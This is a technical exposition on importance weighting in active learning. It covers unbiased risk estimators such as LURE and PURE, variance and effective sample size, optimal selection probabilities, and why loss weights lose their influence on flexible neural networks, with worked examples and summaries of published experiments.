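Annotators usually receive items in batches. A learner that sends them the 100 top-scoring items has the problem just described. It can instead draw the items one by one without replacement, using the current model's probabilities. The model does not change within the batch, so after each draw the remaining probabilities only need to be rescaled to sum to one. LURE then applies without modification. The table for two labels describes a batch of two drawn this way.

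Kool and colleagues describe a shortcut called the Gumbel-top-k trick, which adds independent Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each item's probability and takes the k items with the largest results, in descending order. This gives exactly the same distribution as k successive draws without replacement. For a softmax, the log probability of an item with score s is Ts plus a constant, so a program that now takes the top 100 scores only has to multiply them by T and add the noise first. The selection probabilities used in LURE can be calculated from the original probabilities and the order of the selected items.

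Some batch methods also try to avoid picking near-duplicates by rescoring the pool after each item joins the batch. Each pick can be randomised in the same way, because LURE allows the selection probabilities to depend on earlier picks, even if those items have not been labelled yet.

Another approach flips a separate coin for every unlabelled item. Pydi and Lokhande (2019), in *Active Learning with Importance Sampling*, weight each item whose coin lands heads by 1/p, the inverse of its chance of heads. To obtain about 100 labels, the chances have to sum to 100, and the actual number will vary. The weighted sum is unbiased for the total loss of the items that were unlabelled at the start of the round. It does not cover the items labelled in earlier rounds, and the algorithm of Pydi and Lokhande retrains on the newest batch alone. For the risk of the whole pool, the known losses have to be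 added back, as in PURE:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{already labelled}}\ell_n+\sum_{\text{new batch}}\frac{\ell_n}{p_n}\right).$$

### When nobody recorded the probabilities

Many existing datasets lack selection probabilities. This matters because, as Farquhar and colleagues note from earlier work, datasets often stay in use longer than the algorithms that selected them, and later users may want to train a different kind of model on the same labels.

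The probabilities can sometimes be reconstructed. If the learner used a softmax and the models from each step were saved, rerunning them on the pool recovers the scores. If the learner always took the top score, the selection may still have been partly random. BALD scores for neural networks, for example, are random estimates, and Farquhar and colleagues remark that many applications therefore already have an implicit selection distribution. In principle, one could estimate this distribution by repeating the scoring many times at each step and counting how often each item comes first. They do not try this, and it would be unreliable. An item picked with a true probability of 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of never coming first in 1,000 repetitions, which would leave it without a usable weight, and the weights of such rare picks matter most.

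One could also train a classifier to predict from the inputs which items the learner labelled, and use its predictions as estimates of each item's probability of being labelled. This assumes that similar items had similar chances of being labelled. If the learner labelled everything in one region of the inputs and nothing in another, the labels contain no information about the second region, and the classifier can't supply it.

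A more dependable correction needs some new labels. Kool and colleagues use the fact that summing one part of a population and sampling the rest gives an unbiased estimate of the total, however the first part was chosen. The existing labelled set can therefore serve as the first part. Suppose a pool has 10,000 messages, of which 500 were labelled by some forgotten rule, and a filter trained on other data gets 150 of the 500 wrong. Another 200 messages are then drawn at random from the remaining 9,500 and labelled, and the filter gets 10 of them wrong, a rate of 5 per cent. The estimated number of errors in the pool is 150 + 0.05 × 9,500 = 625, or 6.25 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The unweighted error rate over all 700 labels would have been 23 per cent.

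## What does weighting cost in variance, and which selection probabilities keep it low?

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many runs, but it can be far off in the single run a learner has. In the earlier stream of 1,000 messages, where the filter's true error rate was 4.8 per cent, the learner labelled every doubtful message and each of the rest with probability 0.1. Each of the 18 mistakes among the rest has a weight of 10, so it adds one percentage point to the estimate if the learner labels it. In about 15 per cent of runs the learner labels none of them, and the estimate is 3 per cent, which comes entirely from mistakes on doubtful messages. In about 10 per cent of runs it labels four or more, and the estimate is at least 7 per cent.

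The standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points, hardly better than the 1.4 points from giving every message the same 19 per cent chance of being selected. All the variance comes from the 18 unlikely picks. For a single example with loss ℓ and selection probability p, the weighted loss has variance ℓ²(1/p − 1), which is zero at p = 1, 9ℓ² at p = 0.1 and 99ℓ² at p = 0.01.

### Effective sample size

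A common summary of this cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The formula follows from the variance of a weighted average. If the losses are independent with the same variance σ², then Σwℓ/Σw has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)², which equals σ²/n_eff.

Suppose that 90 labels have a weight of 0.5 and 10 have a weight of 5.5. The weights sum to 100 and their squares to 325, so n_eff is 10,000/325, or about 31. The ten heavy labels make up 55 per cent of the total weight and 93 per cent of the sum of squares. Collecting more light labels would therefore improve precision only a little.

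The effective sample size, n_eff, depends only on the weights, and its derivation assumes that the losses are unrelated to them. If the heavily weighted examples tend to have small losses, the estimate can be much more precise than you would expect from n_eff.

### A bound based on the second moment

When the weights average 1, n_eff is roughly n/E[w²]. The quantity E[w²], the second moment of the weights, also determines how well a learner can choose between models. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, considered n independent draws from one fixed distribution, with known weights and losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate h in a finite class H satisfies

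$$R(h) \le \hat R_w(h) + \frac{2\,w_{\max}L}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\,L}{n}},\qquad L=\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where R̂_w is the weighted average loss and w_max is the largest possible weight. The largest weight appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n, so for large samples the second moment matters more. With weights of 0.5 and 5.5 in the proportions above, 1,000 labels, one candidate and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.15. With equal weights it would be 0.08.

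Cortes and colleagues also showed that, under mild conditions, the weighted loss of some candidate will be off by at least √((E[w²] − 1)/4n) with a fixed positive probability, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on E[w²].

The upper bound also extends to weights with no maximum, as long as their second moment is finite, though the guaranteed error then shrinks more slowly as the sample grows. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) gives detailed proofs for this kind of problem.

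The second moment can be infinite even in simple cases. Suppose the target is a normal distribution with standard deviation 10, and the sample comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation 1. The weight is 0.1 for a point at the centre, about 9 for a point at 3, and about 275 for a point at 4. A few extreme points will then determine which model the learner chooses. For normal distributions, the second moment is finite only if the sampling distribution's standard deviation is at least about 0.71 times the target's. In a simulated classification problem, Cortes and colleagues found that the error rate was still near 50 per cent after 5,000 weighted examples when this ratio was 0.3, but fell fairly quickly when it was 0.75.

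An active learner's draws are not independent and do not come from a fixed distribution, so the bound does not apply exactly. However, the variance of LURE has an exact formula that allows each draw to depend on earlier ones.

### The variance of LURE

Farquhar and colleagues showed that

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat R_{\text{LURE}}] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\ell]}{N} + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{\ell_{i_m}}{Nq_m}\,\Big|\,\text{pool, past picks}\Big)\Big],$$

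where the c_m are the constants that level LURE's weights. The first term is the variance of the pool risk itself, because the pool is only a sample from the population. The second comes from labelling part of the pool and is usually much larger. There are no covariances between steps because each step's estimate is right on average given everything before it.

The variance of the naive estimate has a similar formula, but with the plain loss ℓ in place of ℓ/(Nq) and two extra terms. The first comes from changes in the expected loss of the next pick as the pool shrinks and the model learns. The second comes from correlations between the losses of different picks, and it can be negative because picking one hard item leaves fewer in the pool.

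Whether weighting raises or lowers the variance therefore depends mainly on whether ℓ/q varies more than ℓ. If the learner favours high-loss items, a large loss usually comes with a large q, and the ratio varies less. If it favours low-loss items, the ratio varies more. The pool of four, with losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, illustrates both cases after two labels:

| Selection | Estimate | Bias | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
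|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Unweighted | 0 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Hardest item has triple chance | Unweighted | +0.140 | 0.193 | 0.238 |
| Hardest item has triple chance | LURE | 0 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| One easy item has triple chance | Unweighted | −0.060 | 0.230 | 0.238 |
| One easy item has triple chance | LURE | 0 | 0.334 | 0.334 |

(The unweighted error is the same in every case only because two is half of four.) LURE has less bias and less variance than the naive estimate when selection is good, but poor selection makes it less accurate than the naive estimate, even though it remains unbiased.

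Farquhar and colleagues found both patterns in their experiments on fixed models. For the straight line, where selection used only distances between inputs, the naive estimate had the lowest variance. For the neural network, where selection used BALD, the variances were closer together and LURE had the lowest.

### Selecting in proportion to loss

The best possible selection rule for estimating a fixed model's risk removes the variance from selection altogether. Suppose that the losses are non-negative and that at each step the learner picks an item with probability proportional to its loss:

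$$q_m(i) = \frac{\ell_i}{\sum_{n\ \text{remaining}} \ell_n}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{\ell_i}{q_m(i)} = \sum_{n\ \text{remaining}} \ell_n .$$

The ratio is the same whichever item the learner picks, and it equals the total loss still in the pool. Adding the losses already known to it and dividing by N therefore gives the exact pool risk at every step. PURE and LURE are averages of these single-step estimates, so they are exact too. In the pool of four, the learner would first pick the hardest item with probability 0.6 and each of the easiest items with probability 0.1. The ratio would be 2.0 in either case (1.2/0.6 or 0.2/0.1), so one label would be enough to find the pool risk of 2.0/4 = 0.5. The weights would be very uneven and n_eff would be low, but the estimate would have no error.

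No learner can follow this rule, because it has to know every loss before requesting any label, and the denominator already contains the answer. What a learner can do is predict the losses. If it has a probability for each possible label, the part of the expected variance that depends on q for a single pick is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell_n^2]}{q(n)},\qquad\text{which is lowest when}\qquad q(n)\propto\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\ell_n^2]} .$$

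Imberg and colleagues derived this rule and contrasted it with sampling in proportion to the expected loss. Under the 0–1 loss, an item's expected squared loss is its chance of being misclassified. In the spam example, this chance is 30 per cent for the doubtful messages and 2 per cent for the others, so the best ratio of selection probabilities is about 3.9 to 1 rather than 10 to 1. Labelling 57 per cent of the doubtful messages and 15 per cent of the others would need the same 190 labels on average and reduce the standard deviation from 1.3 to 1.1 points.

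The difference is larger for the logistic loss. Chu and colleagues, and Ganti and Gray, based selection probabilities on the entropy of the predicted label, which is the expected logistic loss if the prediction is well calibrated. An input with a prediction of 0.99 then gets about a twelfth of the probability of one with a prediction of 0.5. The square-root rule gives it about two-thirds, because confident predictions are rarely wrong but have a very large loss when they are, and dividing that loss by a small selection probability would make it even larger.

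### Estimating a loss and estimating parameters

A learner that wants good parameters needs different selection probabilities. In the two-input example with y = 1.5x and equally noisy labels, the best slope has the same expected squared loss at x = 1 and x = 2. For estimating that loss, uniform selection is best. For estimating the slope, labels at x = 2 are more useful. With importance weights, the variance of the fitted slope is lowest when two-thirds of the labels are at x = 2:

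| Share of labels at x = 2 | Variance of weighted slope, times n/σ² |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 67% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.58 |

Imberg and colleagues worked out the general version for weighted fits. For models such as logistic regression, they minimised the expected loss of the trained model by making the selection probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\;x^{\top}H^{-1}x},$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The first factor is the uncertainty of the label. The second is large for inputs that lie far from most of the others, in directions where the data say little about the parameters. The whole quantity under the root is a form of statistical leverage, a standard measure of how strongly one data point can affect a fit.

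Sampling in proportion to entropy is therefore poorly suited to estimating either the parameters or the loss. It ignores an input's position, which matters for the parameters, and it selects inputs with confident predictions too rarely to estimate the loss well. In regression with constant noise, sampling by the same kind of uncertainty would amount to random sampling, although inputs can differ greatly in leverage.

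Imberg and colleagues tested the rules with logistic regression on six datasets, including wine ratings, credit applications and bacterial DNA. Each run started with labels for 25 randomly chosen examples and added 25 more at a time, and they repeated the procedure 10,000 times. Leverage sampling did better than random sampling on every dataset and measure. For the same classification accuracy, the two rules aimed at prediction needed up to 23 per cent fewer labels (median 8 per cent). Entropy-based sampling with weights and the rule designed for estimating the loss each did worse than random sampling on nearly every measure on four of the six datasets.

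Ordinary uncertainty sampling had the lowest misclassification rates, and weighting cannot correct its bias. But its predicted probabilities were less accurate than those from random sampling on four datasets, and they were too extreme on most datasets. That may be acceptable to a user who needs only the more likely class, but not to one who needs the probabilities.

Imberg, Axelson-Fisk and Jonasson (2023), in *Optimal subsampling designs*, later extended the theory to a broader range of sampling problems and criticised the popular A-optimality criterion, which minimises the sum of the variances of the fitted parameters. That sum depends on the units of measurement, so recording a distance in metres instead of kilometres can change which examples the rule selects.

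The criterion remains in use. *Optimal subsampling approach for Cox models under large-scale length-biased right-censored data* (2026) applies it to a standard model of survival times. *Improving optimal subsampling through stratification* (2025) notes that the resulting probabilities are proportional to each example's estimated influence on the fitted parameters. Computing this influence requires the label, so the paper also describes labeling a pilot sample first and using it to predict the influence of the rest. *Optimal Poisson subsampling for quantile regression with large-scale longitudinal data* (2026) covers repeated measurements on the same subjects, and its guarantees still require a condition restricting the inverse-probability weights.

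### When unweighted selection is more accurate

These rules all optimise the selection probabilities for a learner that uses full weights. In *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) asked whether the learner should use full weights. In their setting, a rough preliminary model scores a pool of unlabelled examples, and the learner selects some of them in a single round, then trains with or without weights.

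In the two-input example, a learner that puts every label at x = 2 and uses no weights estimates the slope with variance 0.25σ²/n, compared with 0.36σ²/n for the best weighted scheme. Kolossov and colleagues explain this advantage by the curvature of the average loss around its minimum. The same amount of noise moves the minimum less when the loss is more sharply curved. Here the curvature is proportional to the average of x², which is 4 if every label is at x = 2. Importance weights return that average to its population value of 2.5, whatever the learner selects, and so reduce the curvature.

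The gain can be much larger. For linear regression with a correct model, they proved that unweighted selection can beat the best unbiased scheme by an arbitrarily large factor. In one of their examples, where most inputs are close to 1 in size, a few are as large as 10, and the learner labels only a small fraction, the unbiased scheme has more than 30 times the error of unweighted selection. They also proved, for a wider class of correct models, that some biased scheme always has lower error than the best unbiased one when the learner labels a small enough fraction. The biased scheme in that proof adjusts the weights slightly instead of removing them, so the proof does not show that using no weights is best.

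These results hold only if selection leaves the best-fitting parameters unchanged. If the true relation were y = x², labelling only x = 2 would give a slope of 2 instead of 1.8, however many labels the learner collected. Kolossov and colleagues state this condition and note that without it the error generally does not shrink as the data grow.

Their test on real images suggests that unweighted selection can also work when nobody has checked the condition. The task was to detect cars in street scenes, using logistic regression on 2,048 features and a pool of 34,345 images. Selection favoured uncertain images, and the unweighted version often had a lower test error than the weighted one. It also beat training on the whole pool while using as little as about 40 per cent of the images. When less than 30 per cent were kept, selecting only the most uncertain images did much worse than favouring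 them mildly.

The best unweighted rule in their theory usually selects examples deterministically, so the labels it collects can't be importance-weighted later.

### Floors, clipping and flatter weights

The simplest way to limit the variance is to set a floor on the selection probabilities before collecting any labels, by mixing in a small uniform share as described for pools. The floor causes no bias, but some labels go to items with low acquisition scores.

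Clipping replaces every weight above some limit c with c, and it works on labels the learner has already collected. In a stream, an example with selection probability p then contributes only min(1, cp) of its loss on average, so for non-negative losses the estimate is too low. With c = 5 in the spam example, the 18 mistakes outside the doubtful group count for half on average. The average estimate falls from 4.8 to 3.9 per cent, but the standard deviation falls from 1.3 to 0.6 points and the root mean squared error from 1.3 to 1.1. With ten times as many messages, the unclipped estimate would have an error of only 0.4 points, while the clipped one would still be 0.9 too low. A fixed limit is therefore useful only for small samples, and Cortes and colleagues warn that clipping does not always improve a trained model.

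Raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1 reduces the large weights more gradually. Shimodaira's intermediate weights take this form. A power of one half turns weights of 0.5 and 5.5 into 0.71 and 2.35, which raises the effective sample size from 31 to 76 and cuts the ten heavy labels' share of the total weight from 55 to 27 per cent. The resulting estimate is for a population between the real one and the labelled set. In the y = x² example with nine-tenths of the labels at x = 2, the slope is 1.92, compared with 1.97 without weights and 1.8 with full weights. This bias remains as labels accumulate unless the power also moves towards 1.

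Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights instead of the number of examples, n. This removes the error that arises when the weights in a particular run add up to too much or too little. The estimate is biased because the denominator is random, but under the usual conditions the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In training without a regularisation penalty, the division doesn't change which model minimises the loss, because it scales every candidate's loss equally.

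For estimating a loss, normalising can help or hurt. In the pool of four, it reduces LURE's root mean squared error from 0.334 to 0.274 when an easy item has triple the chance of selection, but raises it from 0.077 to 0.157 when the hardest item does. Good selection pairs small weights with large losses, which keeps their products stable, and dividing by the total weight makes them less stable. Normalising also doesn't help much when the labelled examples barely overlap with the target distribution. Cortes and colleagues observe that the largest weight will then probably exceed all the others combined, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one label.

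## Why can the correction leave flexible models no better or worse?

In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the weights improved fitted lines but not neural networks, which they often made slightly worse. Yet PURE and LURE removed the bias when the network was fixed, and LURE also had the lowest variance. Researchers have proposed three explanations, and more than one could be true. Overfitting may cancel the active learning bias, the weights may make the fitted model more variable, or the weights may have little effect on a model that can fit every label.

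### The training experiments

The main experiment used the same messy version of MNIST as the test on a fixed model, and the same type of Bayesian network, with about 80,000 parameters. Each run began with 10 randomly chosen labelled images and added one at a time, using the randomised form of BALD. After every third label, the researchers trained separate networks on the same labelled images with the naive, PURE and LURE losses. The network that chose the images was always trained with the naive loss, so differences in the results could not come from differences in which images were labelled.

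Across 45 runs, the weighted networks had a slightly higher test loss than the unweighted ones, and weighting hurt accuracy a little more than it hurt loss. The differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers call the unweighted networks' advantage marginal, though larger than chance would explain.

The pattern was similar on FashionMNIST, on a balanced version of MNIST, and with a small fully connected network. Using LURE to train the network that chose the images made almost no difference, and neither did changing the softmax setting T between 1,000 and 20,000.

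One variation used Monte Carlo dropout, which obtains a range of predictions by switching off random units in the network. Importance weights made little difference for these networks. Farquhar notes in his thesis that, on MNIST, the original networks did slightly better than the dropout networks when neither used importance weights, but noticeably worse when both did.

Farquhar and colleagues defend their use of MNIST's simple images by arguing that correction's failure to help even a small network is a stronger result than its failure to help a more complex one. This assumes that correction becomes less useful as networks grow, but its usefulness depends on how flexible a model is relative to its data. A network with 80,000 parameters can easily fit a few dozen digits, while a much larger network may be unable to fit millions of noisy labels in a short training run.

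### Does overfitting cancel the bias?

Farquhar and colleagues explain their result by the opposite signs of overfitting bias, which makes the training loss too low, and active learning bias, which usually makes it too high. For trained parameters θ*, they measure overfitting bias as

$$B_{\text{OFB}} = R(\theta^*) - \hat R_{\text{LURE}}(\theta^*),$$

where R is the loss on new data and the second term is the weighted loss on the training examples.

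They expect correction to help when active learning bias is much larger than overfitting bias, and to make no difference when it is much smaller. When the two are similar in size, they can cancel each other out, so removing only active learning bias could do harm. Their measurements broadly fit these expectations. Overfitting bias was small for the fitted lines, about as large as active learning bias for the MNIST networks, and much larger for the FashionMNIST networks. They conclude that active learning can accidentally regularise a model, meaning that it limits how closely the model fits its training data.

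The difficulty is that cancelling errors in the level of a loss need not improve the parameters that minimise it. The gap between the test loss and the naive training loss splits into two parts:

$$R(\theta^*) - \hat R_{\text{naive}}(\theta^*) = \underbrace{\big[R(\theta^*) - \hat R_{\text{LURE}}(\theta^*)\big]}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{\big[\hat R_{\text{LURE}}(\theta^*) - \hat R_{\text{naive}}(\theta^*)\big]}_{\text{uneven selection}}.$$

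If the first part is 0.3 and the second is −0.3, the naive training loss happens to equal the test loss. The training loss is then a good estimate of how well this network performs, but the match does not show that the network is better than one trained with LURE. An error that is the same for every candidate does not change which candidate training picks.

For cancellation to produce better parameters, the two errors must change in opposite directions as the parameters change. This can happen. Suppose that a yes-or-no classifier gives its preferred answer the same probability c on every input. The value of c with the lowest logistic loss is then the share of answers it gets right. If the classifier is right on 90 per cent of the population but has fitted 98 per cent of a random training set, training will set c to 0.98, which is overconfident. If an active learner chose harder examples and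 the classifier fitted only 92 per cent of them, training would set c to 0.92:

| Fitted confidence c | Loss on the population |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.409 |
| 0.92 | 0.328 |
| 0.90 (the best value) | 0.325 |

Here the harder examples counteract overfitting, and weights that restored the original mix would bring back the overconfidence. But changing c does not change which answer the classifier prefers, so its accuracy stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting also reduced accuracy, by slightly more than it harmed the loss, so the improvement in confidence cannot be the whole explanation.

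They measured active learning bias on a fixed MNIST network, using images it had not been trained on, but measured overfitting bias on networks that had been trained on the chosen images. Murray and colleagues object that the two quantities are not directly comparable. Once a network fits its training images closely, uneven selection can distort the average training loss only slightly. If every training loss is below 0.05 and the weights average 1, the naive and weighted averages are both below 0.05, so their difference cannot offset a gap of 0.5 between training and test loss.

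The FashionMNIST results fit the account less well than the MNIST ones. Overfitting bias was much larger than active learning bias there, so correction should have made no difference, but the weighted networks did slightly worse. The unweighted networks also overfitted more than the weighted ones, when they should have overfitted less if active learning bias restrained overfitting. In the MNIST measurements, one run with a value about 100 times larger than the others caused a spike in the plotted average.

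Farquhar's thesis presents cancellation as a hypothesis that would make the result plausible. This is fair, because the two errors are real and have opposite signs, but no experiment has shown that they push the fitted parameters in opposite directions.

### Networks that should overfit less

Murray and colleagues tried to test the cancellation account with depth uncertainty networks, which are less prone to overfitting. These networks make a prediction after each layer and average the predictions, giving more weight to the depths that best explain the data. With few labels, they can rely on shallow layers, which represent simpler functions, and they can shift towards deeper layers as labels accumulate. If overfitting was why correction didn't help, these networks should benefit from LURE.

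The researchers used the same nine regression datasets as in their test on fixed models, which range from 308 to 45,730 examples. They ran 30 repetitions on the largest dataset and 40 on each of the others. Each run started with 20 or 50 randomly chosen labelled examples and added 10 or 20 at a time using randomised BALD. Training with LURE had almost no effect on performance on new data.

Whether this contradicts the cancellation account depends on which bias was larger, and Murray and colleagues give conflicting answers. They write in their introduction that the networks had more active learning bias than overfitting bias, and later repeat this "at least for certain datasets". But where they report the overfitting measurements, they write that overfitting bias was larger on the three datasets shown. If so, Farquhar and colleagues would also have predicted little benefit from correction.

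The later statement may be a slip. In the next sentence, Murray and colleagues contrast the depth uncertainty networks with dropout networks, which overfitted more, and that contrast would make more sense if overfitting bias had been the smaller of the two. The paper shows both biases only in plots. Until someone publishes the values for each dataset, the experiment is weak evidence against cancellation.

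The networks also overfit less on only some datasets. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) compared them with other Bayesian neural networks on 15 datasets, including the same nine, in *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning*. They tended to overfit less than dropout networks only on the datasets where they also performed better. A fair test of the cancellation account would therefore be to check, separately for each dataset, whether the benefit of LURE grows as overfitting bias shrinks relative to active learning bias.

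### Do the weights make training more variable?

Murray and colleagues suggest that LURE removes a bias but adds enough variance to offset the benefit. They also argue that overfitting cannot cancel active learning bias. For squared loss, a learner's expected error on new data, apart from label noise, is the squared bias of its predictions plus their variance. They count overfitting as variance because an overfitted model changes a lot from one training set to another. Neither term can be negative, so neither can cancel the other. Unweighted training may still be better if it reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias. This would be the same trade-off that led Shimodaira to recommend intermediate weights for samples of moderate size.

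This explanation is compatible with LURE having the lowest variance for a fixed network, because that low variance depended on high losses being paired with small weights. Training reduces the losses on the chosen images, so this pairing can disappear while the weights remain uneven. A low effective sample size then becomes a disadvantage.

Training also depends more on the gradient of the loss, which determines how each parameter changes, than on the value of the loss. Farquhar and colleagues show that the best selection probabilities for estimating a gradient are proportional to the size of each example's gradient, and note that these probabilities differ from one parameter to another. A selection rule that estimates the average loss well can therefore estimate the gradients for thousands of parameters badly.

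The variance explanation is plausible, but Murray and colleagues did not test it directly. A direct test would require training networks on many different labelled sets and checking whether their predictions vary more with weights than without. The selection rule may also have favoured high-scoring examples too weakly for the weights to matter much. Murray and colleagues used T = 10, so an example whose BALD score was 0.1 higher than another's was only 2.7 times as likely to be picked. If most scores were close together, the LURE weights would have stayed near 1, and training with them would have changed little.

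They also note that their T differs greatly from the 10,000 they attribute to the linear regression experiment. But Farquhar and colleagues used 10,000 for the image networks. In their linear regression experiment, they based selection on normalised distances with a setting of 1, so the difference from 10,000 cannot explain why correction helped there.

### When a model can fit every label

In the earlier case of y = x², the weights mattered because no slope could fit the labels at both inputs. A model that can fit every label needs no compromise between them. If every loss is zero, the weighted sum is zero for any positive weights.

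Farquhar and colleagues also note that every labelled point in linear regression affects the whole line, whereas a label in a large network mostly affects predictions for similar inputs. Too many labels in one region of the input space therefore do less harm elsewhere in a large network.

The logistic loss needs a further argument because it never reaches zero. A classifier that separates its training examples, meaning that it gets all of them right, can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, so its parameters keep growing during training. As they grow, the examples nearest to the decision boundary account for most of the loss, and the boundary moves towards the position with the widest gap, or margin, between the two classes.

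A case with two examples shows why weights lose their influence. Let a negative example lie at x = 0 with weight 16 and a positive one at x = 4 with weight 1. The classifier has a boundary b and a steepness s, and its score is s(x − b). For confident correct predictions, the logistic loss is close to an exponential, so the weighted loss is roughly

$$16\,e^{-sb} + e^{-s(4-b)},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad b = 2 + \frac{\ln 16}{2s}.$$

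Without weights, the best boundary is always at 2, halfway between the examples. With weights, its position depends on the steepness:

| Steepness s | Best boundary with weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.39 |
| 5 | 2.28 |
| 50 | 2.03 |

At first, the weight pushes the boundary well away from the heavier example. But multiplying an exponential loss by 16 has the same effect as shifting the example's score by ln 16, or about 2.8. As training makes the scores larger, that fixed shift matters less and less.

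Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. If gradient descent separates the data and the weights lie between 1/M and M for some fixed M, the classifier approaches the same maximum-margin boundary whatever the weights are. After t steps, its remaining distance from that boundary is at most of order

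$$\frac{\ln n + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\,\ln t},$$

where n is the number of examples, γ* is the maximum margin, w is the set of weights scaled to sum to one, and p* describes how much each example determines the final boundary. The weights affect the numerator, so they can speed up or slow down training, but they do not change where it ends. The logarithm of t makes the approach very slow. Halving the bound after 1,000 steps would take a million steps.

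Xu and colleagues show that when a linear classifier cannot separate all the data, the weights have a permanent effect on how it fits the part it cannot separate. They also show that a class of neural networks, trained with a vanishingly small penalty on large parameters, reaches the same maximum margin whatever the weights are. This result is weaker than the one for linear classifiers, because two networks can have the same margin and still make different predictions on new inputs.

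### Experiments with weights on deep networks

Byrd and Lipton had already observed the effect in practical networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). They trained a convolutional network to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, and in different runs they weighted the classes by ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that share.

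The differently weighted networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82 per cent of the 17 weightings gave the same label to a test image, while 78 per cent of networks agreed when they differed only in their random starting values. The first figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers compared majority votes over nine networks for each weighting. Even so, these extreme weights had very little effect on the networks' predictions.

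The weights still had little effect when the researchers reversed 5 per cent of the training labels. With this noise, no classifier could be right about all the recorded labels in the population, but the network could still fit the wrong labels in its training set. Weights can therefore lose their influence even when the model does not describe the population correctly, as long as it can fit its training labels.

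The result also held for BERT, a pretrained language model, after further training to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. But the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle. People normally train BERT on such a task for three or four passes, so the weights would still have mattered in ordinary use.

They also found that removing many images of one class from the training set made the network assign more test images to the other class. Weighting the remaining images to make up for the removal did not restore the balance. The choice of training examples can therefore affect a flexible model even when their weights do not. An active learner's choices may affect the network in ways that weighting the loss may be unable to undo.

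The theory that the weights' influence vanishes covers training that continues long after a model has fitted its data. Farquhar and colleagues stopped training once performance on a separate set of 1,000 labelled images no longer improved, and their Bayesian training method also penalises some parameter settings, so the weights can still influence the result. Vanishing influence may explain why many of their weighted and unweighted networks performed similarly, but it cannot explain why some weighted networks did worse, because the weights must have some influence to do harm.

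### Restoring the influence of weights

Anything that stops the scores from growing without limit can preserve the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of this effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored some of it in one architecture, though they could not identify why. Dropout did not, because it does not prevent parameters from growing.

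Early stopping works because the weights matter most early in training. But the size of the correction then depends on when training stops or how strong the penalty is, and neither is related to how the examples were selected. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose these settings to get the right correction. Xu and colleagues add that a penalty that makes the weights matter more may not improve predictions, because it also changes the margin.

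A different loss function can preserve the influence of weights even when training continues. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the exponential tail of the logistic loss rather than the flexibility of the model. They replace the tail with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/z for a correct prediction with score z. In the case of two examples, the weighted loss becomes

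$$\frac{16}{sb} + \frac{1}{s(4-b)},$$

which is lowest at b = 3.2 for every steepness s. The classifier can become as confident as it likes without moving the boundary back to the middle.

They tested this on 5,000 cat images and 500 dog images, split between training and validation, and used a test set with equal numbers of cats and dogs. A second test used photographs of faces, where some combinations of sex and hair colour were rare in the training set but not in the test set. They trained each network until it fitted all its training labels, and repeated every experiment 10 times. Weights had little effect with the usual loss but improved accuracy with the new one. With weights, networks trained with the new loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the usual loss.

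Raising the unbiased weights to a power of 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the faces gave better results than using them unchanged. Wang and colleagues also analysed a linear classifier trained on τ times as many examples of one class as of the other. A weight of about τ³ on the rarer class balanced the influence of the two classes during training, whereas an unbiased loss would need a weight of τ. When τ is 10, that is a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10.

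For flexible models, then, the weights that make a loss unbiased do not necessarily produce the best classifier. These experiments also involved a large, known difference between the training and test data. An active learner may create a smaller difference, leaving less to gain from any weights.

### Weighted selection that performed well

Some experiments with weighted deep networks have been more encouraging. *Leveraging Importance Weights in Subset Selection* (Citovsky, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that considers examples in random order and selects each with a probability based on the entropy of the current model's prediction. Each selected example gets a weight of 1/p, where p is its selection probability, up to a fixed maximum. A second version needs the label to set the probability, so it suits choosing a subset of labelled data but not active learning.

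The version of the method that needs no labels matched or beat random selection and several standard active learning methods on all six image datasets tested with VGG16, a large convolutional network already trained on other images. It also did best on Open Images, a collection of nine million photographs, once the training set was large enough. That experiment used ResNet101, another large network, and added 100,000 labels in each round.

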